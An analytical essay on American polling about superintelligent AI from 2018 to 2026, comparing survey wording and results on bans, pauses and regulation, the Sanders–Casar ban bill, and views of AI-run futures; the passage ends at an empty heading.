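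Many adults who opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions expected it to be built anyway. When Bryson Gillette asked what would happen, 67% said that it would be developed and 23% that something would prevent it. Even if everyone outside the 64% who were opposed expected it to be developed, at least 31% of adults must have been opposed and still expected it.

The institute said that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing AI of this kind. That may be true for superhuman AI, but seven years earlier Zhang and Dafoe had asked about a machine that many people would call human-level, and got a much milder response.

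### What changes when the machine is stronger

For expert-level AI, 17% of respondents said it should never be built and 40% said not until it is safe, so 57% opposed building it now. Another 22% were ambiguous and 17% were bought in. (Bryson Gillette's executive summary puts the bought-in share at just under one in ten, but the detailed results show 17%.) Opposition to building superhuman AI was only 7 points higher, at 64%.

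The answers within that total changed more, mainly through firmer objections to the stronger machine. The share saying "never" rose by 13 points, from 17% to 30%, while the share saying "not until it is safe" and the ambiguous group each fell by 6. The bought-in group shrank by just 1 point. People who were happy for companies to go ahead with one machine were, on the whole, happy with the other.

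These are net changes, and some people moved in each direction. Bryson Gillette found that, among people against building superhuman AI now, 18% were ambiguous or bought in about expert-level AI. People against building superhuman AI now made up 64% of adults, so this group is about 11.5% of all adults. Their answers are good evidence that the description matters, because the same person answered differently about the two machines in one interview.

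If 11.5% of adults objected only to superhuman AI, and total opposition was just 7 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, then at least 4.5% must have held the odd combination of objecting to expert-level AI but not to superhuman AI. Some of these people were probably undecided or not reading carefully. A few may have objected to expert-level AI because it would take their jobs, but accepted superhuman AI because it would cure their diseases.

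Differences in wording, not just capability, may explain part of the 13-point rise in "never". The description of expert-level AI included the phrase "significant risks", while the one for superhuman AI included "extreme risks" and "enormous benefits". The superhuman description also included the claim that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, possibly within weeks. The idea of a machine designing its own successor is frightening for reasons other than how well the machine performs. To isolate the effect of capability, a pollster would have to change only the level of performance described.

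### Direct questions in 2026

Bryson Gillette's September 2026 survey was less detailed. It found that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but the other 42% could have held any view from strong support to no opinion. Mousicos reported that 61% in the same survey believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

People may well oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it, but the two percentages don't show this. The voters who both opposed building it and expected little control could make up anywhere from 19% to 58% of the sample. Finding the actual share requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how people who gave one answer responded to the other question.

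The word "companies" may also have affected the result. Zhang and Dafoe did not specify who would develop the machine they asked about. A voter could object to OpenAI or Meta building superintelligence and still accept an international project, like the one Good wanted to put under the United Nations. The 2025 survey gives some support for this possibility. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

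Other pollsters asked about a condition for building such machines rather than simple support or opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 82% agreed that companies should have to show that they can control AI "smarter than humans" before building any. Another 8% disagreed, and 10% were not sure.

This majority is larger than the 64% of the previous autumn, but the statement is also easier to agree with. Someone who never wants superintelligence can agree with it, and so can someone who wants it next year with a working off switch. Only people who would go ahead without any demonstration of control have a clear reason to disagree. The 82% is good evidence that voters oppose building such systems without that demonstration, but it doesn't measure how many would want one that companies could control.

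*AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, measured agreement with the demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, using nearly the same words. Of the respondents, 45% agreed strongly and 24% somewhat, 7% disagreed somewhat and 2% strongly, and 24% were not sure. Only 14% were unsure about another statement in the survey, that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly. The first statement used the word "superintelligence" without explaining it, which may account for some of the difference.

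Both surveys drew their samples from online panels. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute explained that it bought its respondents from a supplier of opt-in panels. It reported a margin of error of 4.2 points, whereas a simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1. If weighting explains the larger margin, the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 545 people. The lost precision hardly matters for a result of 82% to 8%, but it would matter for a close one.

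Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March and found that 17% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be beneficial, while 69% expected it to be harmful. The same firm found that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI in general and 41% were pessimistic. Evidently, many people who are optimistic about AI in general do not expect AI more intelligent than humans to be beneficial.

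### Why the results do not form a trend

The table sets out the surveys that asked about building the machine. The percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Machine described | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Strongly support 8%, somewhat support 24%, neither 29%, somewhat oppose 16%, strongly oppose 11%, don't know 12% |
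| Future of Life Institute, expert-level AI | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | As good as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | Never 17%, not until safe 40%, ambiguous 22%, bought in 17%, other 4% |
| Future of Life Institute, superhuman AI | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | The same 2,000 adults | Significantly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Never 30%, not until safe 34%, ambiguous 16%, bought in 16%, other 4% |
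| *AI Principles* | 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | "Superintelligence", with no explanation in the item | Prohibit until safe and publicly supported: strongly agree 45%, somewhat agree 24%, not sure 24%, somewhat disagree 7%, strongly disagree 2% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | "Smarter than humans" | Do not build until companies can show control: agree 82%, disagree 8%, not sure 10% |
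| Bryson Gillette, as Mousicos reported | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Smarter than humans at nearly everything | Oppose companies building it 58%, all other answers 42% |

The main figure for opposition in each survey was 27% in 2018, 64% in October 2025, 69% in February 2026, 82% in June and 58% in September. There is no reason to believe that opposition fell by 24 points between June and September. The figure dropped because the two surveys asked different questions. In June the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should first demonstrate control, and in September Bryson Gillette asked whether people opposed superintelligence.

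The rise from 27% to 64% has the same defect, although it looks more believable. Zhang and Dafoe offered no answer like "not until it is safe", which many of their supporters and neutrals might well have chosen. In the same 2018 survey, 84% of the people who saw the statement "AI is a technology that requires careful management" agreed with it. More than half of Americans must therefore have wanted careful management without opposing high-level machine intelligence, and a "not until safe" option would attract exactly these people.

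A fairer comparison is between the firmest opponents of the most similar machines. In 2018, 11% strongly opposed high-level machine intelligence. In 2025, 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed, and anyone who says "never" would presumably have chosen "strongly oppose" in 2018. The 6-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but it is far smaller than the 37 points between the headline figures. The comparison is still imperfect, because matching a skilled expert is harder than beating the median person.

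Expectations moved in the same direction. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, and 34% expected harm. In 2026, Blue Rose Research asked about AI more intelligent than humans, again a more powerful machine than in the earlier survey, and 69% expected harm.

Repeated polls give better evidence of change, although their questions concern AI in general. The most useful series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and its predecessors. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in June 2026. (It was 37% in 2021, but Pew changed the wording after that.) On this measure, concern rose quickly around the time ChatGPT became famous and had changed little by 2026.

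The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a later rise in the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026. The share hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite a summer of alarming news about AI.

Opinion has also fluctuated. The Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) includes three results on whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led "bad" by 1 point in June 2023, by 20 points in July 2025 and by 1 point again that December. Comparing only the first and last surveys would miss this rise and fall. Gallup (2026) likewise found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

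Opposition to building superintelligence therefore probably grew between 2018 and 2026. More people were firmly opposed, more expected harm, and the general mood was worse than in 2022. Each of these comparisons is weak, but they have different weaknesses and all point the same way. The existing surveys can't show how much opposition grew, so they don't support a claim that it doubled.

### What a valid trend would need

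To measure the trend, a pollster would have to keep asking the same question, with the same description of the machine and the same answer options. The question would also have to stay in the same place in the questionnaire, because people who have just read about extinction may answer differently from people who have just read about spam filters. The pollster would also have to survey the same population and find respondents the same way. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and likely voters differ from both.

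Two surveys would not be enough to distinguish a lasting change in opinion from a temporary one, as the Napolitan figures show. A researcher with a survey from every year could at least do that.

Interviewing the same people again also makes changes in opinion easier to detect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked its panel about AI in February and March and again in June and July. It recruits the panel by random sampling, and 93% of respondents took part both times. If two separate random samples of 1,000 people each have a margin of error of 3.1 points, the margin on the change between them is √2 × 3.1, or about 4.4 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.6, the margin falls to 4.4 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 2.8 points, because many of the chance differences in who was chosen cancel out. However, people who have answered questions about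 superintelligence may then read about it, which makes them less typical of everyone else.

Polls about superintelligence are also harder to compare over time than polls on most subjects. The 2018 definition refers to tasks that are economically relevant "today", so the same words in a 2027 poll would refer to a different set of jobs, some of which AI might already do. Fixing the date in the definition would solve that, but respondents would still be picturing a machine that seems much closer. Zhang and Dafoe's forecasting question partly helps, because researchers can use it to compare people who expect the machine equally soon. The machine did not seem especially remote even in 2018, when the median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028.

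Pollsters can no longer measure opinion in the missing years, but they could still connect the old results to the new ones with a split-ballot experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of a new sample of adults would get the 2018 question and the other half the 2026 question. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% opposed the machine described in the 2018 question and 58% opposed the one in the 2026 question. Then the change of question would account for 13 of the 31 points between the original results, and a change in opinion since 2018 would account for the other 18. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points on the 13 and about 3.6 on the 18. The experiment would need 2,000 interviews, as many as Zhang and Dafoe conducted for the original survey.

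## Whether people want them banned, paused or slowed

People can dislike superintelligence without wanting a law against it, and someone who looks forward to it might still want a law that delays it until schools and courts have adapted. Possible restrictions range from slowing development to pausing it or banning it.

Support should grow as the restriction gets milder. Someone who wants a permanent ban would normally accept a six-month pause, and someone who wants a pause would normally accept slower progress. A survey of 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023 fits this pattern: 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, 69% a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 71% regulation that slows AI down. But the figures are surprisingly close. Either most people who wanted AI slowed also wanted AI smarter than humans banned, or many respondents were agreeing to whatever restriction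 they were asked about.

### Bans in the AIMS survey

The 2023 figures come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which studies how people regard the minds and moral status of AI systems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's first three waves. The researchers asked the same questions of 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023, then asked 1,099 adults mostly new questions in the supplement. They recruited all participants through commercial survey panels and matched the samples to census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, income and education.

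Among respondents, 62.9% supported a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64.4% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The researchers left "artificial general intelligence" undefined because they wanted to know how people understood the term. Answers to another question suggest that many people did not understand it well. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years and human-level AI in five, although most definitions treat them as roughly the same thing.

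In the same year, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov got almost the same result with a different question: 63% said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Because the two polls agree, neither figure is likely to be a fluke of sampling. Their agreement is weaker evidence that people had thought about superintelligence in particular, because AIMS respondents supported every ban in the supplement. The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of five, behind bans on robot-human hybrids (72.3%), AI-enhanced humans (71.1%), sentient AI (69.5%) and the large data centres. The Sentience Institute concedes that it is unclear what people pictured. For example, a person whose hearing aid runs AI software is arguably an AI-enhanced human, but presumably few respondents wanted to ban such hearing aids.

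Fear of losing control does not seem to explain all of the support either. In the supplement, 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents wanted the ban but expected people to stay in control. Some of them may have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs, and some may tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

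Anthis and colleagues write that people became more opposed to building digital minds between 2021 and 2023. Their evidence on bans covers only sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, because they did not ask about smarter-than-human AI in 2021. Support for banning sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. The rise just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but it narrowly missed the stricter threshold the researchers applied to account for the fact that testing many questions turns up some changes by chance.

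A few weeks later, the same question in the supplement got 69.5%. Opinion can hardly have moved 8 points in that time. The researchers point out that the supplement had more questions about risks to humans, which may have made people more cautious, though chance may also have contributed. If the neighbouring questions caused the difference, they had about twice as much effect as the seventeen months of news between the first two waves, which included the release of ChatGPT.

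Support for bans was higher than specialists expected. Before the 2021 survey wave, Anthis and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 24.4% would support a ban on sentient AI, less than half the actual figure.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bans became a national political issue on 3 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

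The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

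*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

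The word "match" makes this ban very broad, because it covers AI that is only human-level. The summary doesn't specify which humans the machine must match or how many domains count as a broad range. A general system at only the "competent" level on Morris and colleagues' scale, three levels below "superhuman", would probably fall under the ban.

News reports described more powerful systems. Cappelletti wrote that the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and Common Dreams described programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The sponsors' own descriptions have also varied. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote in an earlier press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the ban covered systems that "surpass human intelligence", along with any with dangerous abilities such as subverting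 shutdown commands.

This difference matters for public support. The bill's wording is close to Bryson Gillette's 2025 description of expert-level AI. Only 17% of adults wanted to rule out expert-level AI permanently, compared with 30% for superhuman AI.

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress nevertheless found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and supporters of other parties, and 63% among Republicans, even though the bill came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

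A single question covered both the pause and the ban, so someone who wanted only the pause may well have said yes. In the 2025 survey, 64% opposed building superhuman AI at the time, nearly as many as supported the bill a year later. Some of them would accept it once it was proven safe, and they could choose that answer. In the later survey, people with that view had to support or oppose the pause and the ban together, and support was closer to what they wanted. The samples and questions differ too much to prove this, but it would explain how a permanent ban could get more than twice the support that "never" did.

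### Pauses and the pace of AI

The pause in the 2023 supplement was the one the Future of Life Institute had demanded in an open letter that March. Anthis and colleagues copied their question from YouGov, which had found 69% in favour, and got 69.1%. Because the question presented the case for a pause, they also asked a version that presented the critics' view, and support fell only to 65.9%. However, the research group Rethink Priorities found less support that year with a question of its own.

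Two years later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proved safe, and that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The milder policy was again more popular. A pause that requires proof of safety could last for decades, yet it got similar support to a six-month pause, so either many respondents did not mind how long a pause lasted or they did not think about it.

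Most pollsters have asked the simpler question of whether AI is developing too fast. The last column of the table leaves out people who were not sure.

| Survey | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
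| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

Two of these surveys, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), used panels recruited by random sampling. AP-NORC is a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The shares saying "too fast" were nearly identical, at 63% and 64%, but Pew had many more people who were not sure, and AP-NORC had more who chose "about right" or "too slow". Among people with a view, 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's said "too fast", so similar headline figures need not reflect the same state of opinion. The lower AP-NORC share is poor evidence that worry faded over the summer, since people who are unsure may pick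 a middling answer when they aren't offered a "not sure" option. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a higher figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

A clear majority in 2026 therefore thought AI was moving too fast, and hardly anybody thought it was moving too slowly. But these questions were about AI in general, and "too fast" can mean too fast for truck drivers to retrain or too fast for anyone to keep a superintelligence under control. Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from supporting a policy to slow it down. In the 2023 supplement, 49% said that AI was developing too fast, but 71% supported regulation to slow it down, so many people evidently supported slowing AI without having said it was too fast.

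CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but it also found optimism about scientific advances. These findings are compatible with the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill the same month, because stopping all AI development is a much bigger step than forbidding superintelligence. A person could want better medical software, developed more slowly than companies plan, and no superintelligence at all.

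### A ban compared with other rules

A question that offers one restriction measures whether people prefer it to whatever they imagine would happen otherwise. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute made the alternatives explicit by asking the same 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies two at a time:

- **No regulation.** Developers would face no new rules, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.
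- **Guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop them from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the same ban was therefore 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Voters also preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Since 63% preferred the ban to no regulation and 66% preferred guardrails to the ban, at least 29% must have ranked guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last, and so supported the ban only when the alternative was no regulation.

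The effect was similar but smaller for data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

Guardrails beat each of the other two options head to head, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. They also won among Democrats, Republicans and independents separately. But the ban in the June survey is really a pause, since it would end once researchers had proved more powerful systems safe. It would also stop almost any improved model, including ones far short of superintelligence. A voter could sensibly want guardrails for next year's chatbot and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the AI Policy Institute did not offer that combination.

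Guardrails may also be stricter than they sound. A rule that models must not be able to evade human control could block superintelligence indefinitely if nobody works out how to meet it. In the same survey, 82% said companies should demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, which is a similar requirement. How much guardrails differ from a pause in practice depends on who checks compliance and how demanding the checks are.

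### When the question mentions a cost

Restrictions on AI could delay cures, raise prices or let another country get ahead. Politicians mention the last of these most. President Trump resisted a slowdown out of concern that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Most people still favour caution when a question mentions such drawbacks. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to go quickly despite mistakes. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, the wording of both polls favours the cautious answer,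 because few people are against being careful or getting things right. Neither poll specified how much slower AI development would be or what people would have to give up.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gave a reason for each position and found a smaller majority. In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

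The AI Policy Institute gave a fuller account of the costs in several of its June questions, by attaching an argument from supporters and one from critics:

| Policy | Objection in the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models before release | Could slow American AI development | 59% | 23% |
| A formal safety review before release | Red tape and slower innovation | 65% | 19% |
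| Shared safety standards with other countries | China would continue without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

The policy with the explicit warning about China had the lowest support. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it. The policies differ in other ways, so the warning may not be the only reason, but voters clearly care about foreign rivals. In another question, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while only 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate.

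All these policies are much milder than a ban on superintelligence. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but its description of the ban mentioned no drawback. The hard question would be whether Americans should give up superintelligence if China might build it anyway. If 26% opposed shared safety standards after reading about China, more would presumably oppose giving up superintelligence unilaterally. Sanders and Casar try to avoid this problem by seeking a worldwide ban, but that depends on China's agreement.

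### Whether the majorities are a mandate

Campaigners for restrictions can point to majority support in many polls, but that may not amount to a mandate, which is authority that voters give a government to carry out a policy. Politicians have reasons to doubt that the people polled would reward them for acting on their answers.

One reason is that AI may matter less to voters than other issues. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the political magazine The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in the magazine that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters who do not see its impact in their own lives. The magazine's polling partly supports this. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation; the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In March, 21% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI affected their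 daily lives a lot, the same as a year earlier, while 47% said only a little or not at all.

AIMS does not necessarily contradict this. In its 2023 supplement, 72% of respondents agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, but they did not have to rank it against housing or health care, and 30% agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world.

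Backing a popular policy can lose a candidate votes if few of its supporters care enough to change their vote over it. Suppose 68% of voters support a ban and 25% oppose it, but only one supporter in twenty would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in five. A candidate who backs the ban would then gain the votes of 3.4% of the electorate and lose those of 5%.

Some answers also seem weakly held. In the 2023 supplement, 71% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI down, but when the Sentience Institute asked whether people opposed the same regulation, 37% said they did. These add up to 108%, which would be very unlikely if everyone had a settled view. The actual split is probably closer than 71% to 29%, although even 63% to 37% would be a comfortable majority.

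The best reply to these doubts is that the majorities appeared in 2023, 2025 and 2026, in random samples and opt-in panels, and in polls for Fox News as well as for progressive groups. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It had also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results matched closely. That makes it less likely that the institute's choice of respondents skewed its results, but YouGov used the same wording, so the match doesn't show whether the wording did.

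Opinion on regulation also seems fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in the spring that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. When it asked again in the summer, views on regulation had barely changed, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas had jumped from 49% to 61%. People were evidently willing to change their answers when their views changed. The shift also supports Jain and Yank-Jacobs, since a local data centre is one of the few parts of AI that people can see.

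Democrats and Republicans agree more closely on some questions than on others. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

More people also strongly support restriction than strongly oppose it, as far as polls can measure strength of feeling. In the February 2026 survey *AI Principles*, 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, while 2% strongly disagreed. Expressing a strong opinion in a questionnaire takes little effort, but opponents could have done so just as easily and hardly any did.

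Repeated polling can rule out chance and the quirks of a single pollster, but it cannot correct for something that all the questions leave out. The news organisations and university centres, which have no obvious stake in the result, mostly asked about pace, caution and regulation. The questions about forbidding superintelligence came mainly from organisations that take part in the policy debate, and they provide little evidence of what people would give up for a ban. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want enforceable rules and a demonstration of control before anyone builds superintelligence. The evidence that they want a permanent ban is much weaker, because it depends heavily on the 68% from Data for Progress, which includes support for the pause.

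Voters who want enforceable rules have no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, however, people trusted the government's role in AI less than they trusted the companies, engineers or algorithms.

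## What people say when success is assumed

Most American voters want companies to show that they can control superintelligence before building it. They may or may not want it built even then. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argued that if human-level AI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want as well as avert an apocalypse. A few surveys have approached this question by describing futures in which AI works roughly as its makers hope, and most respondents disliked those futures.

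### Belief and value

Whether someone wants superintelligence depends on what they believe would happen and how good or bad they think it would be. A yes or no answer combines the two. In an invented example, Ann and Bill both value a good outcome at +100, a disaster at −1,000 and not building superintelligence at 0, but Ann puts the chance of disaster at 5% and Bill at 15%. Carol sees no danger, but she dislikes the world that even a safe superintelligence would produce, and values that world at −20.

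| | Chance of disaster | Calculation | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | +45 | Yes |
| Bill | 15% | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 | −65 | No |
| Carol | 0% | 1 × (−20) | −20 | No |

Ann and Bill want the same things but disagree about how likely disaster is. With their values, the break-even chance of disaster, p, satisfies 100(1 − p) = 1,000p, so p is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A convincing proof of safety would raise Bill's total to +100 and change his answer, but it would not change Carol's, because she objects to success itself. A yes-or-no poll puts Bill and Carol in the same group, even though better engineering could win over Bill but not Carol.

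People also demand more safety when they value the good outcome less. If Ann valued it at +20 instead of +100, her break-even chance would fall to 20/1,020, or about 2%, and she would say no at 5%.

Pollsters more often measure what people think will happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards, where "likely" meant a chance of at least 61%. That belief doesn't determine whether they should want advanced AI, because the answer also depends on how bad they think the harm would be. If the chance of harm is exactly 61% and a person values the good outcome at +100, the expected value is −22 if they value significant harm at −100, but +8.5 if they value it at −50.

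The values themselves depend on what would happen without the machine, who benefits from it and who controls it, and "Do you want superintelligence?" specifies none of these. Bill valued the machine at −65 and the alternative at 0. If he came to think that a hostile country would otherwise build one, and valued that at −80, he would say yes. A good outcome worth +100 on average could mean +1,000 for a tenth of the population and nothing for everyone else, so people who think they will be in the other nine tenths would expect to gain nothing.

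### Tegmark's twelve futures

Max Tegmark asked about several of these things in *Superintelligence survey* (2017), an online questionnaire that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. He asked "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI", meaning general intelligence far beyond human level. A short introduction suggested that amplifying human intelligence could improve on everything we love about civilisation, then mentioned the worry that the machines would end up controlling us. Respondents therefore had to weigh a hope against a risk, as Ann and Bill did.

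Two further questions came closer to separating value from belief. Tegmark asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of 12 possible futures people preferred. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised all 12. In six of them, a superintelligence exists and at least some people survive alongside it:

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, minds copied into computers and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
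| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good |
| Protector god | An AI makes people happy while hiding well enough that they still feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use it to produce technology and wealth |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes as little as possible, except to prevent another superintelligence |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals |

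All six futures contain a machine far more capable than any human, yet a person could long for one and be horrified by another. Futures that could be called safe also differ. The enslaved god cannot take over, but Conn noted that the people in charge of it could use its powers for good or bad ends. The benevolent dictator harms hardly anyone but leaves people with no say.

Tegmark reported the answers of the first 14,866 people. They had selected themselves, so even with that many responses, their votes are poor evidence about the public. The list of futures is more useful, because it shows how much a simple yes to superintelligence leaves unspecified.

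### What Blue Rose Research found

In November 2026, Blue Rose Research put several hopeful futures to slightly more than 2,000 people, whom it selected to be representative of American adults. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarised the results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% unsure |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
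| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Who makes major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |
| A button that stops AI from advancing | 58% would push it |

Teslo says a life without work is about as popular as an American takeover of Greenland, which 23% favoured in a Pew Research Center survey.

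Not all of these answers assume success. Somebody might push the button because they expect a catastrophe, as Bill would, or because they dislike the future that success would bring, as Carol would. Either reason could also lead someone to want no superintelligent agents. That 45% falls between the 30% who said in 2025 that nobody should ever build superhuman AI and the 64% who opposed building it at least until it was safe, about where one would expect. The questions about work and about AI running the world are better evidence of what people think about success, because they concern what living in that future would be like.

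The button result also looks high compared with other polls. Two months earlier, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Opinion may have turned further against AI in the autumn, or people who wanted slower progress may have chosen the button because the poll gave them no other way to slow AI.

Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti published the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, probably in late 2025, since he described a federal order against state AI laws as imminent. Few respondents liked the idea of pursuing their own interests while machines did the work. Younger people and non-voters liked it more, but fewer than 30% of them thought it was a good thing. Respondents mostly agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

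The same respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and even more of them wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favored private ownership somewhat more than others did, but more of them supported broad sharing than opposed it. Ramamurti detected "a bit of a socialist streak". These answers are about how to divide the gains in a world that most respondents didn't want, and they don't show how many would welcome that world if they owned an equal share.

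There is some reason to be cautious about Blue Rose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, attacked the firm's March slides as a Democratic messaging document. The slides do end by measuring which videos about AI win support for Democrats. ITIF also objected to a question that asked people to choose between helping workers at the expense of tech profits and giving tech companies incentives at the expense of jobs. Respondents chose the workers by 58% to 20%. The objection is fair, because each option combined several things that a person might want separately. ITIF did not show that the November questions had the same fault, but they have a related one, because "a world without work" also combines several things.

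### Teslo's argument

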